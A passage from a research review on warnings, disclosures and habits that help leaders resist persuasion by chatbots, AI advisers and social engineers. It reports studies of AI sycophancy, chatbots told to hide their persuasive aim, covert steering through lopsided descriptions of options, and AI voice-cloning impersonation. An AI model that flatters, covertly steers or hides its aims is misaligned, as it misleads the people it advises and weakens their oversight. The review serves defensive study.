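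Controlled experiments provide clearer evidence about short-term behaviour. For CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, a researcher had strangers telephone employees and try to persuade them to install software, or visit their offices and ask for their electronic keys. Of those who had received no information about such scams, 40% installed the software and 59% handed over the key, compared with 17% and 37% of those who had. In a separate survey of Dutch academics, nobody expected to install the software and only 3% expected to hand over the key, an example of the illusion of invulnerability.

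A campaign against telephone scams still worked after one week but not after two, according to CREST's *The A to Z of Information Elicitation*. Some warnings fail even sooner. In *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*, researchers asked shoppers in a Dutch town for details such as their email address and part of their bank account number. Neither reminders about online scams nor a warning against disclosing personal information protected them effectively.

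People who recognise an approach may also not report it. In 2020, psychologists at MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, sent 300 employees of a medium-sized company three increasingly blatant LinkedIn messages from a fictitious recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. No more than 39% of the employees reported them, according to MITRE's *Economic Espionage*.

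Caputo and colleagues, also at MITRE, then tested whether practice would help. They randomly divided 72 employees into two groups. Both read slides about security and elicitation, much like an ordinary annual briefing. One group then spent about five weeks practising on eight emails and a text message, some malicious and some harmless, and got feedback on what they had reported. Over the next year, while the employees believed the study had ended, the researchers sent 12 more malicious messages and five harmless ones.

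| | Slides only | Slides and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages reported | 31.0% | 54.7% |
| Last malicious message reported, a year after training | 17.6% | 42.9% |
| Harmless messages reported | 8.5% | 18.2% |
| Malicious messages answered | 3.9% | 1.3% |

The difference in answers could be due to chance, but the increase in reporting was large and seems to have lasted the year. This fits the earlier evidence that the effects of prebunking last longer when people practise. The results are also more encouraging than those of the phishing trials, perhaps because everyone in the practice group received feedback, whether or not they had made a mistake.

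It is less clear that practice improved their judgement. Caputo and colleagues report that discrimination (d′) was 1.39 with practice and 1.02 with slides alone. But before calculating it, they multiplied each person's reporting rates for malicious and harmless messages by the share of test messages of each kind. This adjustment favours people who report more messages. Someone who reported every message, and thus showed no judgement, would score 1.08, which is higher than the slides-only average. The usual formula, applied to the group averages, gives roughly 1.0 with practice and 0.9 with slides alone. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect a greater readiness to report any message.

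That may be a good trade-off for a security office. If 10 in every 1,000 unexpected messages were malicious, staff with practice would report five or six of them and about 180 harmless messages, while staff without it would report three malicious messages and 84 harmless ones. Caputo and colleagues regard a false alarm as the least serious mistake, since somebody only has to check the message. False alarms would do more harm if a leader became equally suspicious of an adviser, because rejecting good advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice.

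### Are fewer people recruited?

None of these studies measured recruitment, and there seems to be no public study showing that briefings reduce it. Such a study would be very hard to run because recruitment is rare, successful spies stay hidden, and a service that published its figures would help its adversaries work out which agents it had caught. Few services would also leave half of their officials unbriefed as a control group.

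Suppose that foreign services recruit one in every 10,000 unbriefed officials a year and that a briefing halves the risk. These rates are invented, but they show how hard it would be to detect the effect of briefings. If researchers briefed half of 450,000 civil servants, over a year they would expect 22 or 23 recruits in the unbriefed group and 11 in the briefed group. Even if investigators caught every recruit, the difference would fall just short of statistical significance. If they caught one in five, they would expect to find only four or five in the unbriefed group and two in the briefed group.

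The results could also mislead. Briefed officials report more, so investigators might detect a larger share of the spies among them, which would make the briefing appear to have increased recruitment. Security services may have better evidence in secret, but outsiders can't assess it.

### Inoculation for soldiers

Defensive briefings usually describe an adversary's methods but don't rehearse answers to its arguments. Some researchers have suggested that the US armed forces use inoculation to protect themselves from misinformation and conspiracy theories. In *Inoculation Theory*, Kitsch, Cooley and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research for a military project and called inoculation a scientifically tested method of protecting beliefs and attitudes, but they did not test it on troops.

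A 2013 experiment by Banas and Miller is relevant to anyone preparing a leader to resist persuasion. One page of inoculation text made a 40-minute film clip about 9/11 conspiracy theories less persuasive. But the inoculation had less effect on participants who first read a message that explained how inoculation works and asked them to consider both sides and think for themselves.

An AI adviser could weaken a leader's briefing in the same way, by pointing out that the security staff chose which arguments to refute. This would sound like fair advice, and in some cases it would be fair.

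### A familiar voice

AI has made it easier to pose as someone an official already knows. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people impersonating senior US officials were sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages, often to other current or former officials. In December it traced the activity to at least 2023 and said the impersonators had also posed as cabinet-level officials and members of Congress (the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025)).

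The impersonators typically begin with a subject the target knows well and almost immediately suggest moving to an encrypted app. There they may ask about trade and security policy, offer a meeting with the president, or request a passport copy, money or an introduction to someone else. The choice of subject suggests that they research their targets. An AI could do this research using speeches, interviews and stolen messages, but neither warning mentions AI profiling of politicians.

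The FBI suggests spotting fakes by looking for distorted hands and listening for unnatural delays, but acknowledges that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. Its other recommendations are more dependable because they don't require anyone to detect a fake. It tells officials to find the person's number independently and call back, and families to agree on a secret word. These checks establish who is speaking, but they don't help when a genuine speaker gives bad advice.

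### A second person, and an approved adviser

Most psychological training leaves people to defend themselves, whereas a reporting system brings in a second person. The security officer who receives the report hasn't enjoyed the stranger's company and has no friendship to protect. The officer may also know that three colleagues received the same offer that week, which none of them could have discovered alone. The official can report an approach without winning an argument or being certain that something is wrong. *CI Elicitation*, a pamphlet from the US Defense Security Service, advises reporting any suspicious conversation because elicitation is so hard to recognise.

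The system works poorly if the persuader is an AI adviser that the government has bought and approved. Most of the rules apply to foreign contacts, strangers or people who seek information they shouldn't have, and the adviser is none of these. A leader who follows the four steps will recognise the adviser's profile and see nothing to report. The adviser can also ask openly about the leader's plans, because it needs that information to do its job.

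A leader's staff could adapt the rules by making certain behaviour reportable, whether it comes from a person or an AI. Caputo and colleagues' warning signs include excessive flattery, urgency and requests to move to a less secure channel. A leader could agree to tell an aide whenever the AI presses for a decision that night, suggests keeping something from colleagues, or talks the leader out of a settled policy. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule, and the Scharff experiments suggest that a leader would miss some cases. The aide might therefore need to read the conversations, but those records would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service that stole them.

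A prime minister's aide may also hesitate to raise a concern, because they would be questioning their own boss's judgement. Most officials report to somebody with authority over security. Caputo and colleagues cite a 2003 study of classified workplaces in which employees under-reported suspicious behaviour by supervisors and co-workers, even though reporting was compulsory.

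## Do warnings and AI lessons reduce a chatbot's power to persuade?

In recent experiments, warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them has reduced its effect on their political opinions, perhaps by half. Merely labelling a text or chatbot as AI has made almost no difference, and lessons about how AI works have had mixed results. A warning needs only a few sentences on a screen, whereas asking a leader's aide to watch for an AI's influence takes time, access to private records and some courage.

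### How a warning might work

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published research on forewarning and the thoughts it prompts. Someone who knows that a salesman is about to call can counterargue, which means thinking of objections before he speaks and looking for flaws while he does. It takes less effort to discount the source, giving less weight to everything the salesman says because he earns a commission. Counterarguing should work best against bad arguments, because good ones are harder to rebut, while discounting weakens both.

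People can also defend themselves by reviewing the reasons for their own view. Wood and Quinn concluded that warned people did this when the topic mattered to them and had immediate consequences, or once they had heard the message. The backfire described earlier happened only before the message arrived. A chatbot starts arguing almost at once, so warning people about it should usually make them more resistant.

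Under Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994), people can use what they know about persuasion only once they recognise that somebody is trying to persuade them, which may explain why some warnings do nothing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, argue that a disclosure therefore has to give people new information about the persuader's intentions. Labelling a party's leaflet "political advertisement" adds very little to what readers already know. But a chatbot can seem as neutral as an encyclopedia, so people may not realise that it has taken a side.

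### A few sentences before a conversation

Orchinik and Rand tested their general warning about AI's motives in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle.

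On a 100-point scale, people who read the general warning moved 1.8 points less than unwarned people in the first experiment and 3.2 points less in the second. People who also learned which side the chatbot would take moved 3.5 points less. Naming the side added no detectable benefit, although the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about three points.

Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. This percentage is less certain than the range suggests, because when they pooled the results in points, the reduction was 2.06 points, which would be only about a quarter of the 8.42 points that unwarned people moved on average.

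The two calculations weight the results differently. For the 48% figure, the researchers calculated a percentage for each of 32 comparisons, many involving small groups, and then averaged them. If the unwarned people in one comparison happened to change their views a lot, the warning would look more effective, and the estimate would also look more precise and so count for more in the average.

However, the cruder figure of a quarter could be too low. No group talked with a neutral chatbot, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. Some of the 8.42 points may come from this drift, which a warning can't prevent. The gap of two or three points between warned and unwarned people is more dependable than either percentage.

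The warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100. People may still have trusted the particular chatbot less and discounted what it said.

These experiments measured the effect of a single conversation, held straight after the warning, on issues where both sides usually have reasonable arguments. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on beliefs about facts. Every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade, so the warning was always justified, and we can't tell from the results whether warned people would treat an honest chatbot fairly. The YouTube test had a similar limitation because it included no innocent headlines.

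### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Just before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether knowing this protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on which an earlier AI had been fairly persuasive.

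One group saw no notice. A second saw the EU's "AI generated" label on a card before the conversation and on a banner throughout it. A third saw the label and a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. This group's card also named the position the chatbot would defend and quoted its instructions, including the order to hide its purpose.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the full disclosure. The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Of those who saw no notice, 98% knew this, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

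An earlier experiment on written messages also found that labels had little effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points. The AI label changed that increase by 0.1 points compared with no label, and the results make a reduction of more than about two points unlikely.

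Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also looked for signs of how the full disclosure worked. People who saw it said they had argued back more in their heads than people who saw only the label, and reported feeling about five points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. Both counterarguing and discounting may therefore have played a part. But people answered these questions after giving their final opinion, and those who had not changed their minds may have assumed they must have argued back.

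The transcripts are better evidence because they record what people did during the conversation. People who saw the full disclosure were more likely to openly disagree with the chatbot at least once (15.5%, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice). They also wrote slightly more messages, so they did not resist simply by leaving early. An automated fact-check rated about 96% of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so the disclosure reduced the influence of information that was mostly true but one-sided.

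A government could ask the supplier of an AI adviser for its instructions and show them to the leader. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a disclosure is reliable only if the company providing it is honest. If the AI had aims that its makers did not intend, its instructions wouldn't reveal them. A general warning like Orchinik and Rand's can be given without knowing what the AI is trying to do.

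### A lesson in being a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried a tutorial, LLMimic, that is closer to the game *Bad News*. The player spends about 15 minutes acting as a language model in training. The player predicts the next word in a text, imitates sample answers, then chooses between two acceptable replies to earn a higher reward. The examples include stereotypes and manipulative messages, and at one stage the player produces persuasive advice about losing weight.

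The researchers compared LLMimic with an 11-minute video on the history of AI. After the lesson or the video, each of the 274 American participants talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another asked for money for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels and favoured some it called "featured".

The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after LLMimic than after the video (p = .045), though the true reduction could plausibly be from 1% to 66%. A 42% cut in the odds means a smaller percentage cut in the number of people persuaded. In the video group, 32.4% of people paid the chatbot that had no cause, although no real money changed hands and participants knew this. If LLMimic reduced those odds by 42%, about 22% would still pay.

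It isn't clear why the tutorial worked, if it did. Players rated their knowledge of AI more highly than people who had watched the video, but those with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so Fan and colleagues found no evidence that knowledge or trust explained the result. Perhaps self-ratings are a poor measure of what people learned, or the manipulative examples acted as a warning. Playing a game may also have left people more alert than watching a video. The researchers suggest that future studies compare the tutorial with a more similar activity.

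The tutorial did not clearly make people more selective, because persuasion was less successful in all three scenarios, including the appeal for charity.

### When the chatbot is selling something

Some warnings seem to do little even when they mention the chatbot's purpose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books on display "sponsored" and told the chatbot to promote them. Without a warning, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 55.5% when people knew that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" tag on each of those books.

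The 5.7-point difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the warning was useless, because the plausible range runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. The researchers planned the study to detect effects of about 10 points, and they ran the two conditions a few weeks apart.

But the warning probably did not halve the chatbot's influence. When a chatbot placed the sponsored books first without promoting them, 26.8% of people chose one, so active promotion added about 34 percentage points. Halving that effect would have required a 17-point fall, which is just outside the plausible range.

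Only 40% of the warned shoppers said they had noticed any bias. The researchers later told everyone which books were sponsored and offered them a second chance to swap their book for a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, and it fell just as much among people who had seen the warning and the tags. These people may have known that a book was sponsored without realising how the chatbot had steered them towards it.

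The steering was hard to see because much of it was in how the chatbot described the other books. It described them flatly or added reservations, and people whose conversations contained more of this were more likely to choose a sponsored book. Tagging the sponsored book doesn't show people that the chatbot has undersold the others. An AI adviser could steer a minister in the same way by describing one policy in three lively paragraphs and its two alternatives in a sentence each.

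### Lessons that made people reject good advice

A lesson about AI's mistakes can also make people reject correct answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) had Estonian students in their last year of school spend about four minutes on a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. A control group read only a short introduction to ChatGPT. Both groups then tried eight maths puzzles, each with an answer suggested by ChatGPT. Half of the suggested answers were wrong.

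| | Control group | After the AI lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct suggestions rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in accepted wrong suggestions could easily be due to chance, but the rise in rejected correct ones was statistically significant. Students' ability to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones (d′), calculated from the group averages, was about 0.7 in the control group and 0.4 after the lesson. With only 36 students, this is weak evidence that the lesson harmed their judgement, but it doesn't show an improvement.

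Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau found something similar when they asked people to classify images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to the German research centre TRR 318.

A longer lesson with practice had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised judging a chatbot's answers and improving the questions they asked it. Two days later, everyone used a chatbot to solve science problems and could start with a question the researchers had written. Some of these questions left out essential information.

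Pupils who had attended the workshop used 51.5% of the incomplete questions, while the others used 66.7%. Both groups used the complete questions about equally often. After using an incomplete question, workshop pupils asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop pupils seem to have become more selective rather than generally suspicious. But the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start.

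Asking better questions may not stop a chatbot from agreeing too readily. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found that lessons on AI and prompting made a chatbot less likely to repeat users' mistakes back to them, but it still sometimes did.

### Why the results differ

These studies differ in what they told people, when they told them, what task they set and what they measured.

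| Study | What people learned | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | AI may have motives and select its facts | Political opinions | Two to three points less change |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, label | The chatbot is an AI | Opinions on policies | No detectable effect |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, disclosure | The chatbot's aim and instructions | Opinions on policies | Change cut by half |
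| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | Opinions on policies | No detectable effect |
| Fan and colleagues | How language models learn | Simulated payments and hotel choices | 42% lower odds |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes some books | Choice of book | 5.7 points lower, not significant |
| Puppart and Aru | How ChatGPT works and fails | Use of its advice | More correct advice rejected |

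Wording is the best-supported explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label and a fuller disclosure with the same chatbot in one experiment, and only the disclosure worked. But the disclosure told people the chatbot's aim, its method and that it had been instructed to hide that aim, so we don't know which part mattered. Wording can't explain everything, though, because the shoppers knew that the chatbot would promote some books.

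The effect of a warning may also depend on whether people already have an opinion to defend. Someone with a view on the death penalty can respond to a warning by recalling their reasons for holding it, as Wood and Quinn describe. A person choosing a novel has no such position, and may not mind if the one the chatbot recommends is sponsored. None of these studies tested this by giving the same warning before a political conversation and a shopping task. If this explanation is right, a warning would protect a leader's settled policies better than their decisions on subjects they have never considered.

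There is even less evidence on timing. In the persuasion experiments where a warning or lesson worked, people met the chatbot soon afterwards, and none of those experiments tested the same warning a week earlier. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studied a chatbot that secretly adapted to people's physiological signals. Halfway through the session, people were given information about it. They then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but there was no matching change in how far their attitudes moved. A warning may come too late once a conversation has begun. However, the disclosure always came at the same point, so people might have given lower ratings in the second half anyway.

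That result also shows why the choice of measure matters. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes experiments in which people judged an argument less persuasive, or its source less competent, when they thought an AI had written it. Gallegos and colleagues instead measured opinions before and after the message, and found that the label made no detectable difference. A leader who has read a warning may sincerely call the AI unconvincing and still have moved towards its position. So an aide who wants to know whether the warning worked should write down the leader's view before the conversation and compare it with the decision that follows.

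## Does a warning help against an adviser one already trusts?

The warnings that cut political persuasion, perhaps by half, were about chatbots that Orchinik and Rand had instructed to argue mostly against people's own opinions. A trusted adviser is more likely to agree with the user. Warning people about flattery makes them trust the flatterer slightly less, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes the flattery less effective. Some habits that don't require suspicion, such as asking questions without revealing one's own opinion, look more promising.

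### An adviser who agrees

Someone who expects a sales pitch can listen for its weak points. But a leader who asks whether a plan is sound and hears that it is has no opposing argument to examine, because the adviser is agreeing with the leader's own conclusion. The leader also asked for the advice, and has probably found most of the adviser's past advice useful. Treating every reply as possible manipulation would take time and waste good advice, and a human adviser would soon resent it.

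Researchers also count withheld criticism as sycophancy, as Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026). It is probably the hardest kind to notice, because every sentence in the reply may be true.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their experiments with 2,405 people, sycophantic replies made participants less willing to repair a personal conflict, yet participants trusted the sycophantic AI more. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that the experiments compared the sycophantic AI with one designed to be the opposite. The experiments therefore don't show what participants would have thought without consulting an AI.

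People often fail to notice the flattery. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who asked whether he was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The reply never told him he was right, and it sounds like careful analysis. Steve Rathje and colleagues wrote of people's "blindness to sycophantic AI", according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

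A more objective adviser may be less popular. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective assistant lower on respect and satisfaction than sycophantic ones, and trusted it less than the ordinary version.

An AI may also become more agreeable as it learns about its user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) tested models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Giving a model a stored profile of the user tended to make it agree more, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A leader's long-standing AI adviser would normally have such a profile.

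### Three labels on a flatterer

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning helps. They asked 2,610 people to talk with a version of GPT-4o about a dispute from their own lives, such as one that began when they excluded somebody. They instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user raised it.

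One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The basic banner stated only that the chatbot was an AI. The flattery warning added that the chatbot might agree with and validate people even when they were wrong. The longest banner also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The table shows how the other two changed people's answers, in standard deviations (d), compared with no label.

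| What people rated afterwards | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08, not significant | −0.09, not significant |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06, not significant | −0.01, not significant |

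Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI without reducing its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than their conclusion suggests. People's belief that they were in the right fell by almost as much as their trust in the chatbot's performance, although only the fall in trust was statistically significant. The researchers decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and their results do not rule out that the warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by as much as 0.2.

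Everyone in the experiment talked with the sycophantic chatbot, so it is also unclear how much its flattery influenced them. A reduction of 0.09 standard deviations would undo nearly half the effect if flattery had strengthened people's belief that they were right by 0.2, but only 15% if it had strengthened that belief by 0.6. The labels probably had little or no effect on people's judgement, and a leader shouldn't rely on them.

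One possible reason is that neither warning made people feel any less understood, validated or cared for by the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues think flattery may work through these feelings, while a label only changes what people think when they stop to assess the chatbot. They also suspect that people assume a general warning applies to somebody else, which is the illusion of invulnerability again. They cite J. Marvel and S. Ju (2026), who similarly found that warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

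These participants had known the chatbot for only eight messages. A leader who has relied on an adviser for two years has more reason to trust it and may dismiss the same warning more easily.

### Human advisers with something to gain

Doctors and financial advisers sometimes have to tell clients that the adviser will profit from a recommendation. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment on whether this disclosure protects the client. Volunteers saw jars of coins briefly and from a distance, then guessed how much money each held. An adviser who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. In some of the cases where the adviser gained from a high guess, the guesser knew about the incentive.

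| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

The disclosure did make clients more sceptical. They guessed about $6 below the advice, compared with a little over $3 when they didn't know about the incentive. But the advisers exaggerated by another $4, perhaps because they expected clients to discount their advice or felt it was acceptable to mislead a client who had been warned. As a result, clients guessed higher than they would have without the disclosure.

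Ibrahim and colleagues' labels could not backfire in this way, because the chatbot had the same instructions in every group. The coin experiment is still a reason for caution, because even people who knew exactly what their adviser wanted did not discount the advice enough.

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that people trusted advice less after the adviser admitted a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing would have implied that the adviser was corrupt, and some people felt they should help the adviser earn the money. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later.

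A leader is unlikely to feel guilty about denying an AI adviser a commission, but may feel pressure to follow its advice if the minister who championed it is in the room. Sah's results suggest that someone other than the adviser or the minister should give the warning, and that the leader should decide without either present.

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta's study of obviously insincere flattery is the closest human parallel to the sycophantic chatbot. Participants read a printed advertisement in which a shop praised their sense of style. When they thought carefully about the shop, they took its motive into account. But their quick reactions to it remained more favourable, and these reactions better predicted what they did later. A leader might likewise sincerely believe that an adviser is a flatterer, say so, and still consult that adviser again.

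### Knowing about the slant

Inattention may not fully explain these failures, and a leader who takes the warning seriously may still be misled. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who followed the rules of probability perfectly. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of these users became confident of something false, according to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*. Restricting the chatbot to facts did not solve the problem, and neither did telling the users about the sycophancy.

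United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* explains that the researchers compare this to a prosecutor who can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the evidence is selective. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out the arithmetic of such a case in 2011, and it applies equally to an adviser.

Suppose a leader has to judge 100 plans, of which 30 are good, and approves any plan that is at least as likely to be good as bad. An honest adviser who could tell good plans from bad would recommend only the 30 good ones. A slanted adviser recommends those 30 and 30 of the 70 bad ones. The leader knows about the slant, but each recommended plan still has an even chance of being good, so the leader approves all 60. That produces 30 mistakes, as many as rejecting every plan without advice. Knowing about the slant keeps the leader from doing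 worse than with no adviser, but the adviser still gets 30 bad plans approved.

An experiment by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths shows how selective evidence can mislead people. They adapted a puzzle in which people try to discover the rule behind a set of numbers such as 2, 4, 6. Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers" and sees only even examples will never learn that any rising numbers would fit. Among the 557 participants, 29.5% of those given unbiased examples found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those using ordinary ChatGPT, according to Dewey Labs' *Why Does AI Always Agree With You?*. Participants whose AI was instructed to be sycophantic did no worse than those using the ordinary one.

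### Useful advice from a flatterer

Conlon and Schwardmann found that sycophantic advice can still improve decisions. They gave each of about 1,500 Americans ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing savings between a bank account and shares, estimating a tax bill or deciding how much money to share with a stranger. People first indicated which way they were leaning. They then decided alone in some tasks and after talking with a chatbot for about three minutes in others.

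The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving on average 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. After talking to it, people with opposite leanings made decisions that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than when people decided alone. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% had expected the conversations to push these people further apart. A chatbot told to flatter even more brought people together less, but still did not drive them apart.

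Convergence isn't always an improvement, because a chatbot could also bring people closer together by pushing everyone towards the answer it favours. Tasks with a correct answer provide better evidence, and on these the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. A leader who distrusted the chatbot too much to use it would have missed this small gain.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. Someone who knows roughly how much an adviser favours their view can correct for it and still learn from the facts. On this account, the extra flattery had an effect because it exceeded what people were used to. People who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users, perhaps because they had learned how agreeable chatbots are.

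These results don't contradict the simulation, because an adviser can be useful on average and still mislead people about a particular belief. The tasks were also unfamiliar puzzles and modest choices in which most people had little pride at stake. Someone who has just quarrelled with a friend, or announced a policy on television, may be much happier to hear only one side.

### Asking without giving the answer away

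If an adviser tends to agree with its user, the simplest protection is for the user not to state an opinion. *Ask don't tell*, by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, found that models agreed more when users sounded more certain. Turning the user's statements into questions reduced this agreement more than instructing the model not to be sycophantic.

The leader who wonders whether to drop human review of cyberattacks might ask, "I'm sure this review only adds delay, am I right?", which invites agreement. Asking "What would we gain and lose by ending this review?" doesn't reveal an opinion. An adviser that has read the leader's diary may guess it anyway, and Calacci's results suggest putting important questions to a version with no memory of the leader. That version also won't know the leader's circumstances, so an aide would have to supply the relevant facts without the leader's opinions. These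 studies measured what the models wrote, not what users went on to decide.

A leader's aide can also test how much the adviser's agreement depends on the user's stated view. For each task, Conlon and Schwardmann sent their chatbot two opening messages that differed in which way the user was leaning. The chatbot was about 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the stated leaning. The aide could do the same with a few real questions, using one account that favours the plan and another that opposes it.

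If the adviser supports two opposite plans, its approval is very weak evidence that either is good. Suppose it approves 90% of the leader's good plans and 80% of the bad ones. A leader who was 70% sure of a plan before asking should be only about 72% sure after the adviser approves it. Seeing the adviser praise both plans might also make the danger feel more personal than a warning banner does, though this is a guess.

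### Writing down a view first

To check whether a warning worked, an aide can write down the leader's view before a conversation with the adviser. The aide should also write down how confident the leader is and what evidence would change the leader's decision. The adviser should not see these notes, because they would show it which view to agree with.

There is some evidence that people use AI advice better when they make their own decision first. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's recommendation, including asking for their own decision first. Among 199 people, these methods taken together reduced reliance on wrong recommendations, although people disliked the ones that worked best. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment everyone recorded a leaning, including those who decided alone, so the experiment can't show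 whether recording it helped.

People tend to give their own first opinion too much weight, and writing it down may make it harder to abandon when the adviser is right. Writing it down also does little against simple flattery, because a leader whose mistaken opinion was flattered will still hold the opinion in the note. A rise in the leader's confidence rating after a conversation that produced no new facts might be a sign of flattery.

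### A second adviser who has not heard the first

A second opinion can catch what the first adviser left out, provided that it is independent. Ilan Yaniv, a psychologist who reviewed research on advice in 2004, concluded that combining even a few opinions can make estimates considerably more accurate. The gain depends on how far the advisers make the same mistakes. For two equally good advisers whose errors have a correlation of r, the typical error of their average is

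error of the average = error of one adviser × √((1 + r) / 2)

If two chatbots' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging their answers reduces the typical error by 29%. If r is 0.8, averaging reduces it by only 5%. Two chatbots trained on similar text may well make similar mistakes, and if the leader's messages reveal the hoped-for answer, both may also flatter the leader by leaning towards it. Switching to another company's chatbot may not help much either. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, the average model was about as sycophantic as their own chatbot.

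The second adviser should therefore probably be a person, or at least an AI that has seen neither the leader's opinion nor the first answer. The leader should also commit in advance to hearing the second opinion, because a flattered leader may no longer want one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26), and they expected to have to work harder to make a friend, partner or relative understand them.

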